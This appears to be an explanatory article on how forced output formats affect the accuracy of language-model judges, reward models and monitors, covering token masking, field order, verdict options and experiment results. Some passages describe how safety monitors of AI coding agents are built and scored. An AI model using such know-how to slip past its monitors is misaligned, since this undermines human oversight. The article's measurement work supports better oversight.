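# Do forced verdict formats make language-model judges and monitors less accurate?

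## How a language model is made to give a verdict

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Companies and researchers now use such models to mark other models' answers, supply the scores used in their training, and watch them for misbehaviour. The software that receives the checking model's output can rarely use a paragraph of prose. It needs a word, a number, or a field in JSON (a plain-text format that pairs each piece of data with a label), so engineers force the output into a fixed form. Many of them have long suspected that this makes the model worse at its task. They may be right, but "forcing" can mean three different things, and the evidence is hard to interpret until these are separated.

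### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one, either the likeliest or a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a product. For a prompt x, some reasoning R that the model has already written, and an answer Y made of the tokens s₁ to s_T:

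P(Y | x, R) = P(s₁ | x, R) × P(s₂ | x, R, s₁) × … × P(s_T | x, R, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

For verdicts, the R to the right of the bar is what matters. Suppose a model is marking a sum. If it has just written "168 − 94 is 74, not 84", the word "incorrect" is a very likely continuation. If it has written nothing yet, it has to find the mistake while producing the verdict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation page *Thinking* that a model answering in a single pass has no room for scratch work and no chance to change approach halfway.

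The program doesn't go back and revise a token, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have shaped it. Diffusion language models, which can fill in text out of order, are an exception. When the reasoning comes first, it may largely determine the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines a judge whose required JSON put a reasoning field before the verdict field, and concludes that the verdict only repeated the conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

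### Judges, reward models and monitors

A judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) treat the judging prompt as part of the judge, so changing either the model or the prompt makes a different judge.

Judges usually either score a single answer or choose between two answers to the same question. A score can be a number or a label. Biskupski and Kleber's judges, for example, read a question and an answer and returned a label such as "harmful" or "not_harmful" with an explanation. A typical prompt for choosing between two answers, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), requires the judge to write a short explanation and then output [A] or [B] for the better answer, or [C] for a tie. The judge must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names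 of the assistants.

A reward model also scores outputs, but it does so during training. The training procedure uses its scores to adjust a second model to produce more of whatever scores well. Some reward models are ordinary judges whose scores are used for training, so the model being trained also learns from the judge's mistakes.

A monitor inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviews the tool use and internal reasoning in completed sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people.

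### One wrong subtraction, five output forms

For example, a language model might be asked to grade a solution to this problem: A bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 94 rolls, and gives half of the rest to a food bank. How many rolls does the food bank get? The solution to be graded is:

- Step 1: 14 × 12 = 168
- Step 2: 168 − 94 = 84
- Step 3: 84 ÷ 2 = 42

Step 2 is wrong. The difference is 74, so the food bank gets 37 rolls. Step 3 is sound arithmetic on a bad number, which helps the mistake slip past a quick reader. A judge that catches it could report the fact in any of these forms:

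| Output form | What the judge produces | What comes before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Step 1 holds. In step 2, 168 − 94 is 74, not 84, so the answer should be 37. The solution is incorrect." | The check |
| Reason-then-verdict JSON | `{"reason": "168 − 94 is 74, not 84", "verdict": "incorrect"}` | The check |
| Verdict-first JSON | `{"verdict": "incorrect", "reason": "168 − 94 is 74, not 84"}` | Nothing |
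| Single permitted word | `incorrect` | Nothing |
| Thinking mode, then JSON | A separate reasoning trace, then `{"verdict": "incorrect"}` | The trace |

Free text is easy for a person to read but awkward for a program to process. The two JSON forms with a reason field hold the same information, but in the verdict-first version the judge gives its verdict before writing anything about step 2. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) creates the same contrast in maths problems with a matched pair of prompts. One prompt asks for the reasoning and then the number. The other requires the number first, with no text before the answer heading, and the reasoning afterwards.

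A single-word verdict uses the fewest tokens and restricts the judge the most. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small judges with both a "quick verdict", limited to 10 tokens, and a "reasoned verdict", limited to 8,192, in which the judge reasons step by step first. Some of the models always reason before answering, so under the short limit they used all 10 tokens on reasoning and never reached a verdict.

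In thinking mode, the last row, the model is trained to write a reasoning trace before its visible answer. Anthropic bills the trace as output and shows developers at most a summary of it. Several of the company's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject any request to turn thinking off. When one of these models returns a JSON object containing only a verdict, it may still have reasoned at length first. It may also have skipped thinking, which it can do on requests it treats as simple, and these might well include three lines of arithmetic.

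### Masking, asking, and taking away the reasoning

An engineer who replaces the free-text judge with a one-word judge has changed up to three things at once.

One method is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop. At each step, the software works out from the text so far which tokens the format allows, masks the rest, and samples from those that remain, repeating until the output ends. The format usually comes from a schema, a formal list of the fields and the values each may take. If the schema allows only "correct" and "incorrect", then when the judge reaches the verdict field, only tokens that begin one of those words remain, and they share the probability of the blocked tokens.

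Another method is the format instruction, which requests a format in the prompt without blocking any tokens. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tests the instruction alone by asking models to name a tree either in one word or in JSON, without enforcing either format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, distinguish the instruction from the mask by when each acts. The instruction changes the model's probabilities before the first token is generated, while the mask intervenes during generation. To separate their effects, they keep the prompt fixed and switch the mask on and off.

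An instruction to "Answer in one word" or a 10-token limit prevents the model from reasoning before its verdict, even without JSON or a mask.

The same schema can bring about any of these changes while leaving the other two alone:

- Paste it into the prompt without enforcing it, and the judge gets a format instruction only.
- Give it to the decoder without mentioning it in the prompt, and the judge gets masking only. This tends to go badly. Lee and colleagues left the combination out of their experiments because it produces incoherent output. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns of something similar in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields: without a written request for JSON, the model may emit whitespace until it hits the token limit.
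- Keep the request and the mask, and swap the "reason" and "verdict" fields. Now only the reasoning before the verdict has changed.

Masking can also leave the reasoning unconstrained. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies the mask only after the model closes its reasoning trace, because masking every step would constrain the trace too. The November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same arrangement for Claude, with the grammar applying only to the final answer. Even without a thinking mode, a schema can put the explanation before the verdict, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) does with its judges.

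In everyday use, the interventions are combined. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, when a developer turns on schema enforcement for Claude, the system automatically adds a prompt describing the format. Comparing results before and after turning it on therefore measures the combined effect of requesting the format and enforcing it with a mask.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) shows that changing two things at once can hide the effect of each. (This is Janghoon Lee, not the Lee of *The Format Tax*.) The models had to choose a software tool from a list of ten, or answer "None" when no tool fit. Lee gave small models the same prompt under three conditions: free generation with 256 tokens, generation that stops after the first line, and a first line on which the mask permits only the ten names and "None". On the smallest model, with questions in Korean,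 stopping after the first line lowered accuracy by 20.0 percentage points on the cases where "None" was right. Adding the mask raised it by 19.5 points. A comparison of only free generation and masked output would have shown a difference of half a point, which would have looked like no effect.

Researchers still disagree about whether the format request or the mask reduces accuracy more. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request, whereas *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the request causes almost no loss and the mask causes a large one, though its size varies greatly between models.

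### Where the "reason" field lands

A "reason" field can improve a verdict only if the model writes the reason first, and the developer doesn't always control the order of the fields. OpenAI writes fields in the order of the schema, and its example of a maths tutor puts the worked steps before the final answer. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces the same behaviour for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Before that, the default was alphabetical order, according to documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. Alphabetical order would have reversed the fields in Biskupski and Kleber's JSON, which has an "explanation" followed by an "answer", but it would have kept a "reason" ahead of a "verdict".

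Anthropic keeps the schema's field order, except that required fields come before optional ones. If a developer lists "reason" first but marks it optional, the model writes it after the required verdict. Marking every field as required keeps the reason first. A field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, so Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation and leaving the actual reasoning to thinking mode.

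Some developers instead collect verdicts by forcing the model to call a tool that takes the verdict as its input. Where Anthropic accepts forced calls, the response begins with the call and contains no thinking, so a developer who only wanted tidy output also loses the reasoning.

### Why engineers fix the verdict

The simplest reason to require a fixed verdict format is that free text is hard to parse. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) needed hand-refined rules to extract A, B or a tie from judges' text, covering prefixes such as "Response A", trailing placeholders and labels in several languages. It still counted missing, ambiguous or contradictory verdicts as invalid. Asking for clean output isn't enough, since only a few of the 37 models that Biskupski and Kleber tried consistently returned JSON with no surrounding text.

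A one-word verdict is also cheaper and faster to produce, because it takes a few tokens where a reasoned one may take thousands. This matters for a monitor, which may have to check every message a service handles. Constrained decoding can save time too, by as much as half in Geng and colleagues' tests, because some software fills in the tokens the format requires without running the model for each one.

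Fixed fields also make logs more useful, because an engineer can count the verdicts and compare them before and after changing the model. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends keeping such records for regression testing, but warns that a schema guarantees only the shape of an output, not its content. For the bakery problem, `{"verdict": "correct"}` is valid JSON whether or not the solution is correct.

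### How researchers score a judge

Where the right verdict is known, as it is for the bakery problem, researchers can report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match it. But a poor judge can have high accuracy when most cases have the same label. If nine solutions in ten are right, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate. Biskupski and Kleber instead use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that were bad) with recall (the share of bad cases that the judge flagged) and is low if either is low.

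Often there is no known answer, only opinions, such as which of two essays is better. Researchers then measure how often the judge agrees with people. Some use a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Scores meant to measure accuracy can also measure agreement. For example, one person labelled all of Biskupski and Kleber's data, so their F1 scores strictly measure agreement with that person.

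Monitors need another measure because harmful sessions are rare and every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. Suppose 20 sessions in 10,000 are harmful. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. So researchers fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that the monitor wrongly flags, and measure recall, the share of harmful sessions it catches at that setting. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would face about 100 false alarms, and a monitor that caught 14 of the 20 harmful sessions would have a recall of 70%.

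An engineer needs a graded score to adjust the threshold for a chosen rate. A monitor that outputs only "safe" or "harmful" has one threshold, which nobody chose. To use other thresholds, the engineer has to prompt the model for a numerical score or read the verdict distribution, the probabilities the model gave to each permitted verdict before the program picked one.

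## What probability theory says about restricting a verdict

Constrained decoding hands the probability of the blocked tokens to the permitted ones, in proportion to what each already had. If Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at some step, then:

P_mask(s) = P(s) / Z, if the format permits token s

P_mask(s) = 0, if it doesn't

Masking divides each permitted token's probability by Z, which is never more than 1, so that probability can rise but not fall. Nguyen and colleagues build on this to prove that masking by itself cannot make a correct answer less likely. However, the proof depends on conditions that real judges often don't meet.

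### The no-harm proof

Take the prompt x and the reasoning R as fixed, and let Y* be the correct answer, made of the tokens s₁ to s_T. Without a mask, the model writes Y* with a probability equal to the product of its step-by-step probabilities. With a mask, the software divides each of those by the Z for that step, so:

P_mask(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z lies between 0 and 1, and so does their product, so dividing by the product can't lower the probability of Y*. For a judge that samples its answer, expected accuracy is the probability of the correct answer, so it can't fall either. It rises if, at any step along the path to Y*, the mask removes a token to which the model gave some probability, and it stays the same if the model was already certain to keep to the format.

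The same conclusion holds for the many judges that always take the most likely token instead of sampling. If such a judge would have written the correct answer without a mask, each token of that answer was the most likely at its step, and it is still the most likely after the mask removes some of the alternatives. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *CRANE* that, more generally, a sound constrained decoder does not change an output that already fits the format.

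The proof needs the format to permit the correct answer, and Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the parser can't read it, even if any person would accept it. One of their examples is a model that wraps its JSON in a Markdown code fence, the row of backticks that marks off code. Many pipelines strip the fence and read the JSON inside. If a pipeline does this but the schema doesn't allow a fence, the mask blocks one way the model would have reached correct answers, and the guarantee no longer holds.

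A restriction can also change the verdict unnoticed, because many models have two tokens for the same digit, one with a space in front and one without. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, and the rating changed depending on which set of digit tokens they permitted. They always took the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the change.

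For example, suppose the right rating is 4, and the model puts 0.60 on "4" with a leading space, 0.05 on "4" without one, 0.10 on "3" without one, and the rest on other tokens with a space. Counting both spellings, it has a 65% chance of being right. If the schema permits only digits without a space, that chance drops to 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%, and the chance of a 3 is 67%. An engineer who writes "digits 1 to 5" in a schema probably hasn't considered the space. Hamilton and Mimno report that most of the models they tested did 5 to 10% better with it.

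The other condition is that the reasoning already exists. R appears on both sides of the comparison, so the proof concerns two judges that have produced the same reasoning and differ only in how they may write down the result. It doesn't cover a format that cuts the reasoning short, which changes R, or a prompt sentence asking for JSON, which changes x. If the mask applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, Nguyen and colleagues find no general result, because the mask may remove good lines of reasoning, bad ones, or both.

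### A verdict of one token

Suppose a judge comparing two answers assigns probability 0.35 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.40 to "neither". The format permits only A and B, whose total probability, Z, is 0.60. After masking, A has probability 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.583 and B has 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.417.

The mask splits the "neither" verdicts between A and B in their existing ratio, so their ranking doesn't change. If A is the better answer, the judge is now right 58.3% of the time instead of 35%, as the theorem implies, but it also wrongly picks B 41.7% of the time instead of 25%.

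Whether that is an improvement depends on how a "neither" is handled. On a leaderboard that scores every abstention as a failure, the extra correct verdicts raise the score and the extra wrong ones don't lower it. In a system that sends unclear cases to a person, the mask replaces 40 referrals in every 100 cases with about 23 correct verdicts and 17 wrong ones.

If "neither" was the correct verdict, its probability has fallen from 40% to zero. A judge that always prints its most likely verdict would have printed "neither" but now prints "A", and the reader cannot tell from the output that another verdict had more support.

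It also matters which outputs had the missing 0.40 of probability. They might be verdicts that neither answer is good, or they might be openings such as "Looking at the two answers", in which case the mask prevents the judge from reasoning before it gives a verdict.

When the permitted verdicts already hold nearly all the probability, Z is close to 1 and the mask changes little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests this with judges choosing between two answers. It compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the verdict position and takes the larger, which is equivalent to masking every other token and picking the more likely of the two. The result matched the verdict the same judges wrote when free to generate text in 98.3 to 99.3% of cases, depending on the judge. For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the match was 92.0 to 97.7%, but there the method used the average over the whole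 scale instead of the most likely number. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in either case. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted four models to "Positive" or "Negative" on film reviews, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

### A verdict of several tokens

Restricting a verdict has stranger effects when the verdict takes more than one token. Suppose the format permits only "A wins" and "B wins". Without the restriction, the judge begins with "A" 60% of the time, but the answer usually becomes "A tie" or "A and B are equally good", and "wins" follows "A" only 10% of the time. The judge begins with "B" the other 40% of the time, and "wins" then follows 90% of the time.

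A token mask checks only whether the next token can be part of a valid verdict. Both "A" and "B" can begin one, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%. Once the judge has written "A", the mask permits only "wins" next, so a judge that was going to call a tie declares A the winner instead.

The slow alternative is to let the judge write freely, throw away anything invalid, and try again until it gives a valid verdict. A free attempt gives "A wins" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "B wins" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. So 42% of attempts are valid, and 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% of those are for B.

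| Result | One free attempt | Token masking | Retry until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wins" | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| "B wins" | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| Invalid | 58% | 0% | 0% |

So with the same model and the same prompt, masking favours A and retrying favours B by a wide margin. The no-harm theorem still holds, because it compares masking with one free attempt and counts invalid output as wrong. Both valid verdicts are more likely under the mask than in the free column. If B is right, masking raises accuracy from 36% to only 40%, while retrying raises it to 86%.

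The order reverses because the software divides the two verdicts' probabilities by different Zs. With a single token, it divides every permitted verdict by the same Z, so their order can't change. Here the second step has a Z of 0.1 on the path to "A wins" and 0.9 on the path to "B wins". Dividing by the smaller number gives A the larger boost, so the mask most strongly promotes the verdict that the model was least likely to finish once it had started. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the distortion that builds up this way a "projection tax".

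Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, produced the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it gets right about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a format that permits only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1, the share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model often started with 0, and the mask then permitted only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the same format for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should appear 1/17 of the time, but under masking 00000 appears half the time.

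### Correcting for dead ends

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling valid outputs in the model's own proportions, which is what retrying does. To do this without retrying, the software must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing unconstrained from that point, would produce a valid output. They call this chance the expected future grammaticality. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem and calls the factor the survival probability. In the example, "A" gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "B" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives the 14% and 86% in the table. Ordinary masking in effect treats the chance as 1 whenever it is above zero.

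For long outputs, nobody can compute the factor exactly, because that requires adding up every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from repeated outputs. It generates the first with plain masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers the weights of the tokens that led there. In the example, suppose the first output is "A wins". The mask removed 90% of the probability after "A", so ASAp lowers the weight of "A" from 0.6 to 0.06 and leaves "B" at 0.4. The next output then has a 13% chance of starting with "A". After ASAp has also tried "B", that chance becomes the exact 14%.

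ASAp's first output is no better than masking's, so it doesn't help a judge that needs one quick verdict. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the algorithm has to encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, which is slow when there are many. Özgü and colleagues measured ASAp's running time at up to 20 times that of masking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no limit on how many attempts plain retrying may take.

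Some corrections need less computation. Özgü and colleagues estimate the missing factor with a small add-on trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per format, each labeled valid or invalid. It brings the output distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking does, measured by KL divergence, and takes at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself to fit the format, and gains an average of 9.8 points over masking on three structured-output tasks. None of this work tested verdicts; the formats were things like database queries and formal expressions.

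A judge rarely needs these methods. If there are only a few permitted verdicts, the software can compute the probability of each complete verdict and rescale those probabilities, which gives the exact answer and takes only a few short runs of the model. Better still, the engineer can choose verdicts that differ in their first token and don't begin anything else the judge might write, which rules out "A wins".

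"Aligned" here also means faithful to the model's preferences, which may be wrong. If A was in fact the better answer, masking gets it right 60% of the time and the corrected method 14%. Correcting the distortion therefore improves accuracy only to the extent that the model's preferences among valid outputs are accurate. If Lee and colleagues are right that the format request is the main cause of the loss, a better decoder can recover only a small part of it.

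### What a model cannot compute without writing

So far the reasoning R has stayed fixed, but removing it introduces a different kind of limit. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a language model with a fixed number of layers, restricted to a finite list of outputs, can compute only functions in the complexity class TC⁰.

The class comes from the theory of circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, with the input going in at one end and the answer coming out at the other. In TC⁰ each gate counts its inputs and switches on if enough of them are on. The circuit can grow wider for longer inputs, within limits, but the number of gates between input and answer stays the same however long the input gets. It can do a great deal of work side by side and only a fixed number of steps one after another. A language model producing a single token is in much the same position, because the text passes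 through its layers once. (The proof also assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.)

TC⁰ includes counting, addition and multiplication, so the theorem does not rule out a judge recognizing in a single step that 168 − 94 = 84 is wrong.

Finding out whether you can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets is probably outside TC⁰. Banerjee and colleagues use this example because it is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which complexity theorists widely believe to be different from TC⁰. If the theorists are right, no model of fixed depth can answer every such question with an immediate yes or no. Some judging tasks require the same kind of search, such as when a monitor checks whether a password read in one part of a program could reach the internet through a chain of function calls.

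Writing intermediate steps removes the barrier. For any computation that a Turing machine (a standard model of a computer) can carry out, some fixed-depth language model can do the same by writing about one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues use complexity theory to show that it is enough to extend a restricted format to reason-then-verdict output, where the model reasons before answering in the original form.

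The limit applies equally to a judge that answers in one word only because the prompt requires it. It doesn't conflict with the no-harm proof, because that proof compares judges that do the same reasoning, while this theorem is about judges that do no reasoning.

This result is hard to apply to a real judge because it is asymptotic, describing what happens as inputs grow without end. Real inputs have a maximum length, and for any fixed length some circuit of fixed depth, possibly a very large one, gets every case right. So the theorem doesn't give an error rate or a length at which a particular judge begins to fail. A model could be wrong on a few contrived maps and right on every one it meets in practice. The positive result about reasoning shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training produces it.

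The theorem still implies that, if the classes differ, no training or prompt can get a fixed-depth model to answer such questions in one token at every size. If a check involves more dependent steps as the material gets longer, it's reasonable to expect one-word verdicts to get worse on the long cases first. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary judging involves such checks.

### When the right verdict is not on the list

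Requiring a one-word verdict could make a judge less accurate in three main ways. The request for a format may change the answer the model was going to give, the format may leave no room to reason, or the list of permitted words may not include the correct one. In the last case, even a very good judge cannot give the correct answer.

The best evidence on missing options comes from *Cherry-pick Override*, which gave judges a claim and human-selected evidence for and against it. The dataset's creators had labelled the evidence as conflicting for 150 of the claims. Some judges could answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence", while others could also answer "conflicting". These results come from a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini that voted by majority.

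| Judge and options | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Accuracy on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no "conflicting" option | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Panel, no "conflicting" option | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| Panel, with "conflicting" option | 18.7% | 78.0% |
| Panel, with "conflicting" option, any one vote for it decides | 10.0% | 67.0% |

Without the option, the judges nearly always picked a side. They rarely chose "not enough evidence", which would have been the wrong label anyway because there was plenty of evidence. Adding the option cut the rate of picking a side by 70 points. It also lowered accuracy by 17 points on claims where the evidence did point one way, because the panel withheld some verdicts it had previously got right.

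The 70 points overstate the effect of the option alone. The prompt that introduced "conflicting" also listed four situations that call for it, told the judges not to collapse such cases into "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When four newer judges got the same four labels with neutral wording, they picked a side on 59 to 64% of the conflicting claims, against 21 to 48% with the strong wording. Nobody tested those four judges without the option, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the option and how much from the instructions and examples. The neutral wording also produced fewer false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims.

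Offering judges a "conflicting" verdict does not ensure that they use it. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel could answer "conflicting" but answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 reexamined the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. When asked in a fresh conversation only whether the evidence went both ways, they found the conflict in about two thirds of these claims and quoted a passage from each side.

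All these rates depend on the dataset's labels being right. Its annotators agreed reasonably well overall (kappa 0.619), but there is no separate figure for the "conflicting" label, which is presumably the hardest to agree on.

Judges that compare two answers behave similarly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges with no way to decline picked a winner in all 1,000 blind comparisons. Under two other prompting schemes that allowed "no selection", they declined between 710 and 937 times. The rates differed noticeably between those two schemes, so the rest of the prompt matters here too.

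But picking a winner is sometimes better than declaring a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied. It then directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs for which the study's reference standard favored one answer. It chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, ranging from 66.3% on close pairs to 94.1% on lopsided ones. Those ties came from coarse scoring and hid real differences. However, every pair in the test had a winner, so declaring a tie could never be correct, and the comparison prompt still allowed ties. The result therefore supports asking for a direct comparison, but not removing the tie option.

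A missing option can also distort the comparison with human answers that people use to choose a judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers questions to which both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers, such as whether a borderline comment is toxic. A person and a judge may both see the comment as borderline, but when forced to choose, the person may tend to say "yes" and the judge "no". Their recorded answers then disagree even though their opinions match. Another judge's forced answers may match the person's even though their opinions differ.

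Guerdan and colleagues tested this on five commercial models rating the toxicity of online comments. The model that ranked first under the usual validation, which forces one label per comment, performed 34% worse than the model they would have picked by allowing more than one reasonable answer. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

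## Experiments on output format in problem solving

Researchers have mostly tested output formats on models solving problems such as maths questions and logic puzzles, and much less on models judging other models' work. Problem solving is easier to study because every question has a known answer. Even so, the results range from losses of more than 60 percentage points to clear gains, largely because the researchers changed different things along with the format.

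### The first dispute

The dispute began with Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, who tested five models of that period. They compared four ways of getting an answer:

- **Natural language:** the model reasons step by step in ordinary text and then answers.
- **Two calls:** the model answers in natural language, and a second call converts the result into the required format.
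- **Format instruction:** the prompt asks for JSON, XML or YAML with a reasoning field and an answer field.
- **JSON mode:** the provider's software guarantees valid JSON.

Three of the tasks needed reasoning. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, and in Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. The other four were classification tasks, including DDXPlus, in which the model picks a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

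| Task | Model | Natural language | JSON instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
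| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest drop in accuracy from a format instruction, from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K. However, about 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse, and its accuracy returned to 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields. Parsing failures can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss of 27 points on the same task, because almost all of its JSON was valid. Its accuracy also recovered, to 74.7%, when the prompt didn't specify the fields.

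The order of the fields is a simpler explanation for the scores close to zero in JSON mode. On Last Letter, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model had to give the joined letters before writing out the individual ones, so its score of 1.8% mostly reflects the loss of reasoning.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode tended to improve accuracy. It doubled Gemini's accuracy on DDXPlus, and Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers prevents mistakes in choosing one. On the other three classification tasks, JSON mode lowered these models' accuracy by at most 5 points and raised it by up to 10.

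Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software and so has a commercial interest in the question. His main complaint is that the prompts differed between conditions. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. This is close to masking without format instructions, which produces incoherent output.

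Kurt also shows how much measured accuracy depends on the scoring method. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to pick the final answer out of each response. On one set of recorded Last Letter responses, this gave an accuracy of 57%. On the same responses, a strict text pattern gave 35%, and a few patterns that Kurt wrote by hand gave 61%.

Kurt then rewrote the prompt, added a worked example in the right format, and ran Llama 3 8B with and without a mask. With the mask, accuracy rose from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. These are small gains from one model. The Last Letter test has 150 questions, so a gain of 4 points is six questions. His schema also required an answer of exactly four letters on that test, which rules out some wrong answers.

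Geng and colleagues repeated the test with Kurt's prompts, Llama 3.1 8B and four masking programs. The model had to write JSON with a reasoning field followed by an answer field, with or without a mask. Accuracy on GSM8K was 80.1% without a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one. On the other two tasks, the masks raised accuracy by at most 3.3 points and never lowered it. The best results came from Guidance, whose developers also host the benchmark.

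Geng and colleagues describe how a mask could cause an error. If it blocks the comma when a model is about to write "89,000", the model might write "890000" instead. But their measurements suggest that such errors are rare, at least when the prompt describes the format and the model can reason first. Both conditions asked for JSON, so the measurements don't show whether asking for it had already lowered accuracy.

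### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues measured both effects. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four commercial ones. The tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the templates put the reasoning before the answer. If a response didn't parse, the scoring software searched the text for the answer, so a correct answer wasn't marked wrong because of a missing bracket.

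The table gives the average change in accuracy from free text on the maths, science and logic tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format request | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
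| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

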